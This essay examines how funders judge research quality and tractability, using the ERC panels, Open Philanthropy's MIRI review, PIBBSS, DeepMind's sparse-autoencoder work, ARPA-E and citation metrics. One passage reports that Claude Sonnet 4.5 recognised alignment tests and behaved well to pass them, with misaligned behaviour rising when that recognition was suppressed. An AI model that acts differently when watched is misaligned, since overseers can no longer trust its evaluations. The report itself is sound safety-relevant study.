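Using several experts helps, because averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance of the error by *n*. On Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's estimates for the Wellcome papers, the average scores of two separate panels of three would correlate at between 0.35 and 0.63. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the experts share.

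### Expert panels at the European Research Council

Between 2015 and 2022, the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, had panels of three or four experts grade projects two years after they had finished. The council's report *The ERC pioneering years* (2024) covers about 40% of the projects from its first seven years of funding, chosen at random within each field and type of grant.

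The ERC took more care over independence than fellowships usually can. It barred experts from grading any project they had helped to select. At least one member of each panel had never served on an ERC panel or held an ERC grant, and had not applied for one in the previous five years. Panel members each wrote reports on their assigned projects, then met for a day or two to agree on a final report for each project. They had the original proposal, the lead researcher's final report and an analysis of citations, though the ERC told them to concentrate on the science.

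The expert panels judged 20% of the randomly sampled ERC projects to be scientific breakthroughs, 58% major advances, 20% incremental contributions and 2% no appreciable contribution. The ERC concludes that it succeeded in selecting excellent research. The random sampling is a strength, since a funder that picks its own examples can make any portfolio look good. But the panels did not grade any projects that the ERC had turned down, so we can't tell how much the selection added. The experts also knew that every project had won a prestigious grant, which may have raised their grades, as publication in a famous journal seems to.

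The number of breakthroughs is hard to believe. The ERC defined a breakthrough as revolutionary work that had created or rapidly changed a paradigm, or as findings or tools that had "swept through a field". In the 2020 round, panels gave this grade to 17.9% of 225 projects, sampled from 823 that had ended within a single year (European Research Council, 2021). If the sample was representative and the grades were accurate, about 147 of one funder's projects that ended in a single year met this definition. It is more likely that panels gave the top grade to roughly the best fifth of the projects they read.

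This would also explain why the share of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant while the number of new grants a year grew from nearly 300 to 900. The ERC sees no sign that it is running out of excellent projects to fund, and takes this as a reason to expect more breakthroughs from a bigger budget. But the constant share, like the steady MATS ratings, could equally mean that experts adjust their standards to the projects they are judging. The yearly share varied between 16% and 25%, but with samples of about 225, chance alone would produce a range of about 15% to 25%.

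The top grade is also too broad to identify hits. With a Pareto exponent of 1.2, the best 20% of projects hold about 76% of the value, and the best 1% hold 46%. Even if the panels had picked out the best fifth perfectly, the best 5% of their "breakthroughs" would hold about 60% of that group's value but have the same grade as the rest.

The ERC's experts also rated 83% of the breakthroughs as high-risk and high-gain, compared with about 65% of all projects. Part of this difference arises because they rated the projects after seeing the results, when a project that had transformed its field was bound to count as high-gain. To find out whether bold projects are more likely to produce breakthroughs, the ERC would need risk ratings from before the work began.

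The panels' explanations for poor results are more useful than their grades, because a funder can act on them even if it doesn't trust the grades. Apart from general underperformance, panels most often blamed overambition, such as too many goals, too small a team or too little time. They also criticised some researchers for settling for safe partial results. Some projects failed because a reasonable hypothesis was wrong, and the panels thought testing the key assumption early would have helped.

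### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The ERC's fields are large, so it can find qualified people who had no part in a project. The early AI safety field was so small that this was sometimes nearly impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was working on Agent Foundations, a highly theoretical programme on how an advanced AI system could reason reliably, including about itself. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, and made an unusual effort to assess the quality of the research.

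MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The staff and advisers then met for a full day to discuss it.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on theorem-proving software. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks. Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant and gave $500,000 for one year, which was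 still MIRI's largest grant to date, according to MIRI (2016).

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the money partly because it did not fully trust its own review. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had been thinking about MIRI's research problems the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI, and Open Philanthropy thought his deeper understanding might be the reason. But Christiano had worked with MIRI on some of its earlier research, so the person best able to judge the work was also one of the least independent. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for results from newer staff, so the reviewers did not see a representative sample of MIRI's work.

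Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, responded point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He agreed that two of the papers were not particularly compelling on their own. One gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relationships between them. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. MIRI was interested in the incompatibility between the simplest versions of the two methods. Trying to combine the methods led to a more general theory called logical induction, but MIRI had not yet published it, so reviewers who read one paper at a time had little chance of seeing the connection.

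MIRI had also predicted before the review that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares had given a 20% chance that outside reviewers would call the first paper good, and an 8% chance for the second. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were almost no evidence about its progress, since they were about equally likely either way. But a group doing poor research could make the same prediction and be just as accurate.

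One critic thought it much more likely that the research was weak, pointing out that few organisations could expect a more sympathetic hearing. If MIRI could not convince Dewey in 100 hours, the critic argued, it had little prospect of convincing the wider field. Soares blamed his own communication, and said that Dewey's notes partway through had revealed many misunderstandings. I think the critic's argument gives donors a good reason to wait, but I am less persuaded that it shows the research was weak, because MIRI's claim could at least be tested. If the two papers were steps towards something better, an expert should be impressed by logical induction.

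In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the yearly amount of the first grant. Its main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the money was conditional on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere.

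On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is a reasonable way to use expert opinion in hits-based giving. If most experts are unimpressed and one very good one is excited, a project's average score is low, but its chance of being a hit may be higher than that of a project everyone rates as fairly good.

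Relying on the most favourable review can also easily mislead a funder. If a paper is worthless and each of 12 reviewers has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic by mistake, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be. Open Philanthropy had some protection because it cared about who the enthusiastic reviewer was, and it said that it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone. A funder that plans to act on its most favourable review should decide how many people to ask before it starts, and should count the ones who were not impressed.

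## Signs that a line of research is tractable

Tractability is how much progress we can expect from further work on a problem. A research bet is a line of research that someone funds to find out whether it leads anywhere. It can be worth its cost even if it produces nothing that impresses a reviewer, because it may show the funder whether to pay for the next project. Learning that a line of research leads nowhere is useful if it saves the funder from a more expensive mistake.

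### What a pilot project is worth

Suppose a funder is considering a large project in a new direction. The project costs 5, and pays 20 if the direction is good and nothing if it is bad. If there is a 20% chance that the direction is good, the expected value is 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1, so the funder should turn the project down.

Now suppose the funder can first pay 1 for a pilot. Pilots give encouraging results in 70% of good directions and 20% of bad ones, and the funder continues only if the results are encouraging. The table shows what would happen on average with 100 directions.

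| | Good directions | Bad directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Encouraging results, funder continues | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Discouraging results, funder stops | 6 | 64 | 70 |

The 100 pilots cost 100 and the 30 follow-ups cost 150, while the 14 successes return 280. The profit is 30, or 0.3 per pilot, from directions that were not worth funding without a pilot.

The plan makes a profit even though 70% of the pilots lead to no follow-up and more than half of the follow-ups fail. An evaluator who judged each pilot by its own results would probably close the programme.

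The plan is profitable only if the funder is willing to stop after a discouraging pilot. If it always continues, the pilot only adds cost and the plan is worth −2. The pilots also have to be reasonably accurate. If 28% of bad directions gave encouraging results instead of 20%, the plan would lose money.

The number of stops doesn't show how accurate the pilots are. If 30% of pilots came out encouraging at random, 70% would still end in a stop, but the plan would be worth −1.3. Only the follow-ups would show the difference, with a success rate of 20% instead of 47%. With the same error limits as before, telling these rates apart takes about 20 follow-ups, and so nearly 70 pilots. A fellowship with 20 projects is too small for this comparison, so it has to learn what it can by examining why particular projects went well or badly.

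### The 2022 PIBBSS portfolio

One aim of the first PIBBSS fellowship, in summer 2022, was to learn how tractable its kind of interdisciplinary research is. Twenty fellows and 14 mentors took part over 12 weeks. Afterwards PIBBSS reviewed the projects in six areas. Two of them concern "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning advanced versions of today's machine learning systems.

| Area | What the projects were about | Fellows | Projects |
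|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Concepts of agency, optimisation and cognition | about 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | Adaptive behaviour in systems of different types and sizes | about 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | Neuroscience and the nature of minds, including artificial ones | about 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | Ideas from other sciences applied to topics such as interpretability and machine deception | about 5 | 5 |
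| Socio-technical ethics | Ethical and social effects of current machine learning | 2 | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | Machine learning experiments and engineering | 2 | 2 |

The first three areas, all conceptual, had nine of the 18 projects. PIBBSS judged that roughly half of these nine had generated "research momentum", a term it did not define. Some projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment also gained momentum, but their tractability varied more and mentors were less enthusiastic afterwards. The successful ones were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning.

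PIBBSS attributed the difference to vocabulary. Philosophers and physicists already study questions much like those in the conceptual areas, and the fellowship only had to nudge them towards the versions that matter for alignment. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to deep learning first has to work out which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, and most of that work remains to be done.

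The easier areas were also further from practical use. PIBBSS expected conceptual work to help mostly indirectly, for example by improving later interpretability research, but thought the foundations of prosaic alignment were very likely critically important. A funder that favoured the areas where progress came most easily would have moved money away from the work closest to making real systems safe. PIBBSS instead planned to teach more machine learning, give these projects more research support, and put more weight on applicants' machine learning experience.

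This may have been a good decision, but the evidence for it is weak. Suppose five of the nine conceptual projects gained momentum, and one of the five projects on prosaic foundations did. If both groups had the same chance of success, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 24% of the time. The evidence for a link with machine learning background is no stronger. Even if every fellow with that background had succeeded and all the others had failed, chance alone would produce such a perfect match among five projects at least one time in ten.

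It is also unclear whether the fellows got stuck because of the problem, their own backgrounds or the programme. If nobody yet knows how to connect evolution to deep learning, better-prepared fellows may get stuck too. If the fellows lacked the right knowledge, the remedy is to select different fellows. PIBBSS also says it taught too little machine learning, so a better course might have been enough.

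The successful projects count against the most pessimistic explanation, because they show that somebody could make progress in 12 weeks. They are less useful for distinguishing the effect of selection from that of teaching, since both would produce fellows who know more machine learning. Those fellows may also have succeeded because they chose more manageable questions. PIBBSS could have tested this by giving similar questions to fellows with and without a machine learning background, or by pairing some of the biologists with machine learning engineers.

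In the 2023 fellowship, the typical fellow had about three more years of research experience. Nora and Dusan, who ran it, also added a six-week residency, three written project reports and a closing symposium. They were considerably more excited about the resulting research, which included some new approaches to interpretability. One fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over directly to interpretability, and that some may not lead to anything useful. A research bet should provide this kind of information.

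The people and the programme changed at the same time, so the better results don't show which change mattered. Changing both at once was reasonable for an 18-person fellowship, which had more reason to improve quickly than to run a clean experiment. But a funder that wants to copy only the cheapest change can't tell from the 2023 results whether it would work on its own.

### MIRI's 2017 research directions

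In 2017 MIRI started new research directions, separate from the Agent Foundations work that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. Nate Soares was most excited about an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual machine learning methods. MIRI did not publish most of this work.

In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress, although the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory.

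MIRI changed course without settling this question. It argued that alignment research has to succeed before somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks), so researchers should give up work that is going too slowly to finish in time, even if it might eventually succeed. Many at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, and a few staff tried to rescue the project, but this took time they could have used to look for a better plan.

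The decision to stop a line of research depends on how much time is left as well as on the results. Suppose a line of research has a 50% chance of working if researchers get another 20 years. Someone who thinks they have an 80% chance of getting those 20 years would give it a 40% chance of working in time, while someone who thinks they have a 20% chance would give it 10%. These two people could agree about everything the research had achieved and still disagree about whether to continue.

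MIRI's verdict is credible partly because an organisation that lives on donations has little obvious reason to exaggerate its failures. But other researchers couldn't inspect the unpublished work, so they learned that a direction had failed without learning which ideas to avoid. MIRI later clarified that it was scaling back only the 2017 directions and was still pursuing work related to agent foundations. It had no replacement ready, since its leaders were just as pessimistic about most other proposals, and it then spent several years exploring other options.

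### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites these activations using a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each latent would match a concept people can understand. They had no list of the model's true concepts to check against, so they mostly measured how accurately the latents could reconstruct the activations and how few latents this took.

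In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a more practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will eventually be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Google's model Gemma 2 9B. They expected that a classifier using only a few latents would ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

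The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

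On unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

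The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the autoencoders lost relevant information.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but they did not call the method useless. It had helped them notice that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They fixed this before comparing the autoencoders with a linear probe. The probe also benefited from the fix, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

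The team found their results unexpectedly hard to interpret. Their autoencoders might have been bad at finding the model's concepts, in which case better training could help. Or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could underperform.

In the discussion of the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks similarly objected that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks argued that a negative answer would count as much against interpretability in general, or against the choice of task, as against sparse autoencoders. A member of the team replied that the decision also rested on other failed applications, known defects of the method, and the difficulty of finding convincing uses for it.

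Marks is right about the single experiment, and the team had already said it was less sure that an ideal autoencoder should win. The other tasks strengthen the case for cutting back, because one badly chosen task can't explain all the results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. The accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, called the results "substantially more negative" than those its authors had posted a few months earlier. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Google DeepMind tests, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

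*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. So a team could get good reconstructions, the usual sign of progress, while missing nearly all the features it was looking for.

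Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team later said it had made "significant tactical errors" by tracking reconstruction and sparsity instead of practical tasks. It felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could make activations interpretable. In terms of the earlier example, its pilots were likely to look encouraging whether the direction was good or bad.

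A team at Google DeepMind now looks for a "proxy task", an objective test whose result would change its mind about whether it is getting closer to its real goal. It aims to spend at most two weeks on open-ended exploration, and to move on if it hasn't found a proxy task by then. The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal other researchers had trained into a model.

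### How ARPA-E managers changed or ended projects

The US agency ARPA-E, which funds risky energy technology, makes decisions like these routinely. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its programme directors rate every project each quarter. Green means the project is on track, yellow that it has missed milestones but can recover, and red that it has missed major milestones and may not recover. The table shows what happened to projects one quarter later.

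| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of ARPA-E projects rated red had a better rating by the next quarter. If ARPA-E had ended every project at its first red rating, it would have ended 39% of its projects. It actually ended 25 early. The National Academies give the total number of projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so that is between 6% and 11%.

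Some of the recoveries may not reflect technical progress. When a project misses a milestone, the programme director asks why, and may then ease the target, postpone it or drop it. At least 45% of projects had milestones added or removed. A project could therefore turn from red to yellow because the research improved or because the target became easier, and ARPA-E did not record the reasons for changes in enough detail to show which.

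This flexibility is still sensible, because a missed milestone can mean the original target was unrealistic. But it makes the rating weaker evidence for an outside evaluator, who would need to compare the original milestones with the revised ones.

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how managers changed project budgets and timelines. Managers responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that had their budget or timeline cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management can reduce risk across a portfolio and, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, make public research funding more productive.

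The comparison accounts for the cut projects being smaller, so it is consistent with managers having cut the right ones, but it can't rule out that the cuts themselves disrupted the work. It also leaves out the worst mistake, stopping a project that would have become a hit. In the pilot example, six of the 70 abandoned directions were good, and the funder would never find out which ones. For a funder that depends on hits, it also matters whether managers expand promising projects as quickly as they cut back weak ones, and ARPA-E's managers seem not to have done so.

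### Lakatos, Feyerabend and when to stop

In an account published in 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a general way to tell good lines of research from bad ones. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its researchers protect. When an observation contradicts the programme, they keep the core and change other assumptions. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away known results.

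When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This could have been an excuse, but they used it to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

By this test, sparse autoencoders look progressive as a tool for discovery but much less so as a way to break a model down completely into its concepts. They have revealed facts about models that nobody had planted, such as internal signs of whether a model knows anything about a particular person or place. Better reconstruction scores don't count for much, because researchers designed the new versions to achieve them. The prediction about unfamiliar prompts was risky, and it failed.

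Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test has no practical force without a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so researchers can always say that theirs needs a little longer. If someone sets a limit, the researchers can ask why it shouldn't be a year later.

Some lines of research recover after decades of contrary evidence. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, contradicted this, and better measurements did not remove the problem. About a century later, chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout had been roughly right about the individual atoms, but a funder that judged his idea by its first fifty years would have dropped it.

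Lakatos accepted that scientists could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record, but he also thought research foundations could refuse to fund it. Feyerabend's objection applies here too, because the test doesn't specify when a foundation can refuse.

A funder can instead base its stopping point on costs and payoffs. In the pilot example, the follow-up costs 5 and pays 20 if the direction is good, so it is worth funding only if the chance of a good direction is above 25%. A discouraging pilot lowers a 20% chance to about 9%. A funder who started at 60% would be at 36% after one discouraging pilot and should continue, but a second independent one would lower the chance to 17%.

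This doesn't fully answer Feyerabend, since people can still dispute the starting probability and the payoff, but it does let a funder stop without proving that the direction can't succeed. MIRI did much the same when it cut back work on a theory that many of its staff still had some hope for.

### When early progress misleads

Some problems are easy to make progress on because the tools already exist, whether or not the answers matter. AFFINE, which held a month-long seminar on alignment theory for thirty people, argues that AI safety doesn't yet have a satisfactory statement of its central problem, so the only reliable way to produce visible results within months is to adopt an existing framework too early. Funders and fellowships that want quick results then steer newcomers towards easier but less important problems.

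The PIBBSS review partly supports this, because its easiest areas were those that shared a vocabulary with established fields. But these were the conceptual areas, close to the work that AFFINE considers neglected. How easy work looks depends on who is doing it. A philosopher may find agent foundations more accessible than an experiment that a machine learning engineer could finish in a week.

Problems can also look easier than they are because of how researchers measure success. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

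Slow progress can also make a tractable line of research look intractable. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained the uses of their theories before they had them, and a rule that work must prove useful within ten years would have been a poor guide. This is a fair warning against demanding practical results from all research, but like any list of famous successes, it leaves out the researchers who were just as patient and got nowhere.

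AFFINE's seminar shows how hard it is to judge work that is supposed to be slow. AFFINE wanted participants to think freely, without worrying about output. It said it couldn't measure whether they had, but believed it had succeeded, and pointed to the number of whiteboards they had filled. Participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, which shows that they valued the month, but participants in a seminar that was making no progress might have been just as enthusiastic.

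Tractability also changes over time. AFFINE expects AI to keep improving fastest at well-specified problems with answers that are easy to check, which would leave people to find the right questions. Google DeepMind's team thinks some topics are best left until models are more capable. A project that stalled in 2022 because a fellow couldn't program the experiments might take an afternoon with a current coding assistant. A funder should therefore record why each project stopped and check now and then whether the reason still holds.

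## Counting publications and citations

Outsiders can check a published paper more easily than a mentor's rating or a team's sense of its own progress. A paper shows that somebody finished a piece of work and let others read and criticise it. Citations give some idea of whether other researchers found it useful. Both are easy to collect, and two evaluators who agree on what to count should get the same number.

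Publication counts leave out a lot of work. A fellow who finds that an approach fails may never write it up, and one who writes software or advises a company may have no papers at all. Researchers may cite a paper because they built on it, disagree with it or need a reference for their introduction. If evaluators add up each fellow's papers, they will count a paper by three fellows three times.

### The MATS publication tracker

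MATS tracks what its alumni publish. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 31 of the 33 fellows in cohort 6.1 had at least one tracked paper, compared with 12 of the 87 in cohort 9.0. Fellows averaged 37.8 citations in cohort 6.1 and 2.2 in cohort 9.0.

These groups differ in who they include as well as in age. Numbers ending in .1 are extension phases, and the tracker lists each fellow under the last phase they took part in. Cohort 6.0 therefore contains only people who left after the main programme, while those who stayed on are in 6.1. Cohort 9.0 has no separate extension group yet. Combining each cohort's main and extension groups gives a better comparison.

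| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, extension | Published, all fellows | Average citations, all fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% | 44 |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% | 35 |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% | 16 |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% | 7 |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | none yet | 14% | 2 |

Extension fellows have more time to finish a paper, and MATS also selects them. For the 5.1 extension, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had found funding. Including fellows who didn't do the extension lowers the share of cohort 6 who published from 94% to 76%. The share could be even lower, because MATS has mentor ratings for 95 fellows in that cohort and the tracker table lists only 75. Some of the other 20 may be listed under a later cohort, but if all 20 are missing from the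 table and none of them published, the share is 60%.

Most of the remaining gap could be due to time, since cohort 6.0 had about two years to publish and cohort 9.0 had about six months. Suppose 14% of fellows publish their first paper within six months, 40% of the rest do so in the next six months, and 30% of those still without a paper do so in each of the two half-years after that. After two years, the share with a paper would be 1 − (0.86 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 75%, which is almost exactly cohort 6.0's current share. The totals are therefore consistent with cohort 9.0 doing just as well as cohort 6.0 did, or much worse.

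To compare cohorts at equal age, an evaluator needs the date of every paper and citation. She can then compare the share of each cohort that published within six months of finishing the programme, and the citations each paper received in its first year, leaving out papers less than a year old. To use the older cohorts' later results as well, she can estimate the chance of a first paper in each half-year from all the fellows who have reached that age, and multiply as in the example above.

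It helps to count publications at more than one point after a programme, because a programme that only speeds up papers will look better at six months but no better at two years. In a survey of MATS alumni, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

The closest MATS has come to publishing an equal-age figure is a survey about five months after the 5.1 extension, which found that roughly 75% of fellows had published. But only 18 of the 36 fellows answered, all of them had been through the extra selection, and forum posts and code counted as publications. The figure for peer-reviewed papers is ambiguous because MATS gives it in one place as 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of everyone, and in another as 57% of the whole cohort.

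Even a perfect equal-age comparison would partly measure whom the programme admitted. MATS built models to predict from fellows' applications who would publish. When comparing a fellow who published with one who didn't, the models gave the higher score to the one who published 72% to 78% of the time. They would do worse on new fellows, since MATS tested the models on the same people it used to build them. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the best single predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's existing publication record. A programme can therefore raise its paper count by admitting people who already publish a lot.

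### Unpublished work at PIBBSS

After its 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. It also said too little of this progress had become something others could read, and called this perhaps the main thing to improve.

PIBBSS gave several reasons why some fellows had not published their work. Some were still working on their projects and wanted to wait for more mature results, and some had submitted papers and were waiting to hear back from journals or conferences. Others were checking whether publishing their findings could be dangerous. Some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research, so they might never need a public write-up. Fellows with academic careers also tended to aim for papers when a forum post would have been quicker. PIBBSS left decisions about publishing to the fellows and their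 mentors.

A reader asked why PIBBSS had named work it was excited about without linking to it. PIBBSS answered that individual projects were outside the scope of its review, and that one of the two teams working on a dynamical-systems view of goal-directed behaviour had posted updates. It offered to discuss a more detailed report with evaluators, within the limits on what it could share.

Each of these is a good reason not to publish a particular project, but outsiders can't tell promising unpublished work from unpublished work that went nowhere. The people who counted 6 to 10 successes had also run the fellowship and were applying for money to run it again, so the offer of a private report was worth taking up. A funder could ask an independent researcher to read the unpublished drafts under a confidentiality agreement and report only how many showed real progress. Because "unfinished" is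 a much better explanation after three months than after three years, it would also help to have a public list of projects, each with a reason for not publishing and a date to review it.

In 2023, PIBBSS added three project reports, at the start, middle and end of the programme. Each set out the research goal, the plan, how the work might reduce risks from AI, how the project could fail, and progress so far. Nora and Dusan thought this improved the amount and quality of work that outsiders could follow. The final symposium had about 170 visitors, and the organisers published a list of what all 18 fellows had worked on. They marked one paper as published, on using tort law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and noted that one fellow submitted no written work.

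An evaluator who counted only published papers would have learned little about the other 16. With the list, she could read about a new algorithm for a problem in decision theory, or experiments on groups of language models inspired by army ants, and ask a specialist for an opinion. The reports also give a fellow with a negative result something to hand in.

### Novel papers and delayed citations

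Early citation counts may be a particular problem for programmes that combine distant fields, as PIBBSS does. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (*Bias against Novelty in Science*, 2016; final version in *Research Policy*, 2017) studied the citations of all 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large database of journals.

They measured novelty from the journals in each article's reference list. If an article cites a journal on insect behaviour and a journal on machine learning, and no earlier article cited both, the pair is new. A new pair counts for more if researchers rarely cite the two journals alongside the same other journals. The article's novelty score is the total over its new pairs.

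Only 11% of articles made any new combination. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field. They compared these articles with ones that made no new combinations, allowing for differences such as field and number of authors.

Highly novel articles were riskier than ordinary ones. Over 14 years, the spread of their citations was 15% wider, and their odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year were 40% higher. They also had 26% higher odds of being cited by another top-1% article than ordinary articles with the same number of citations. If 10 in every 1,000 ordinary articles reach the top 1%, about 14 in every 1,000 highly novel ones do. That advantage is useful across a large portfolio, but novelty doesn't help much in picking individual winners, because about 986 of every 1,000 highly novel articles still don't reach the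 top 1%.

Highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel articles, which made new combinations but scored below the top 1%, took even longer to gain an advantage. According to *Bias against novelty in science*, a VoxEU summary by the same researchers, they were at a disadvantage when citations were counted over less than five years and had a clear advantage only after nine.

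Standard citation measures often count citations over only two or three years. A funder that uses them to decide which programmes to renew would tend to favour the conventional ones, even if it wants hits. Judging papers by the journals they appeared in doesn't solve the problem, because highly novel articles came out in journals with an 18% lower impact factor. Asking experts in the author's own field doesn't solve it either, because the novel articles' extra success came from citations in other fields.

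The measure of novelty is crude. It gives a surprising mathematical proof a score of zero if the paper cites only the usual journals, and adding an irrelevant reference from a distant field can raise a paper's score. The study also uses citations as a proxy for value. The delay may be shorter in machine learning today, where researchers post papers online and build on them within weeks. But the study is large, and the direction of the bias makes sense because people in another field need time to find a paper and work out how to use it. Studies that follow research over decades find even longer delays.

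### Whether citations agree with expert judgement

The UK government uses expert panels to assess research at its universities every few years, and the results help determine how much funding each university gets. In the 2014 assessment, called the Research Excellence Framework, panels gave each publication between one and four stars. About 30% received four stars, for "world-leading" research. An official review, *The Metric Tide*, compared these ratings with citations and found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4. It concluded that citations should support expert judgement without replacing it.

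Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK*, objected that the official review had compared individual papers, while the exercise was meant to assess institutions. They compared the share of each institution's papers that received four stars with the share that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was above 0.8 in physics, chemistry, clinical medicine, public health and economics, about 0.7 in several other fields, and only 0.39 in mathematics.

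Both results can be right, because errors in individual papers partly cancel out in an average. Suppose citations and expert ratings correlate at *r* for single papers, and a share *b* of the variation in each comes from lasting differences between institutions that affect both in the same way. For averages over *n* papers, the correlation is

[*b* + (*r* − *b*)/*n*] / [*b* + (1 − *b*)/*n*]

With *r* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, the correlation between citations and expert ratings rises to about 0.64 for 20 papers and 0.88 for 100. So citations may be a reasonable substitute for expert ratings of a large physics department but a poor way to judge one paper or one fellow. A fellowship cohort with 20 papers is somewhere in between, and its papers may also cover several fields with different citation habits.

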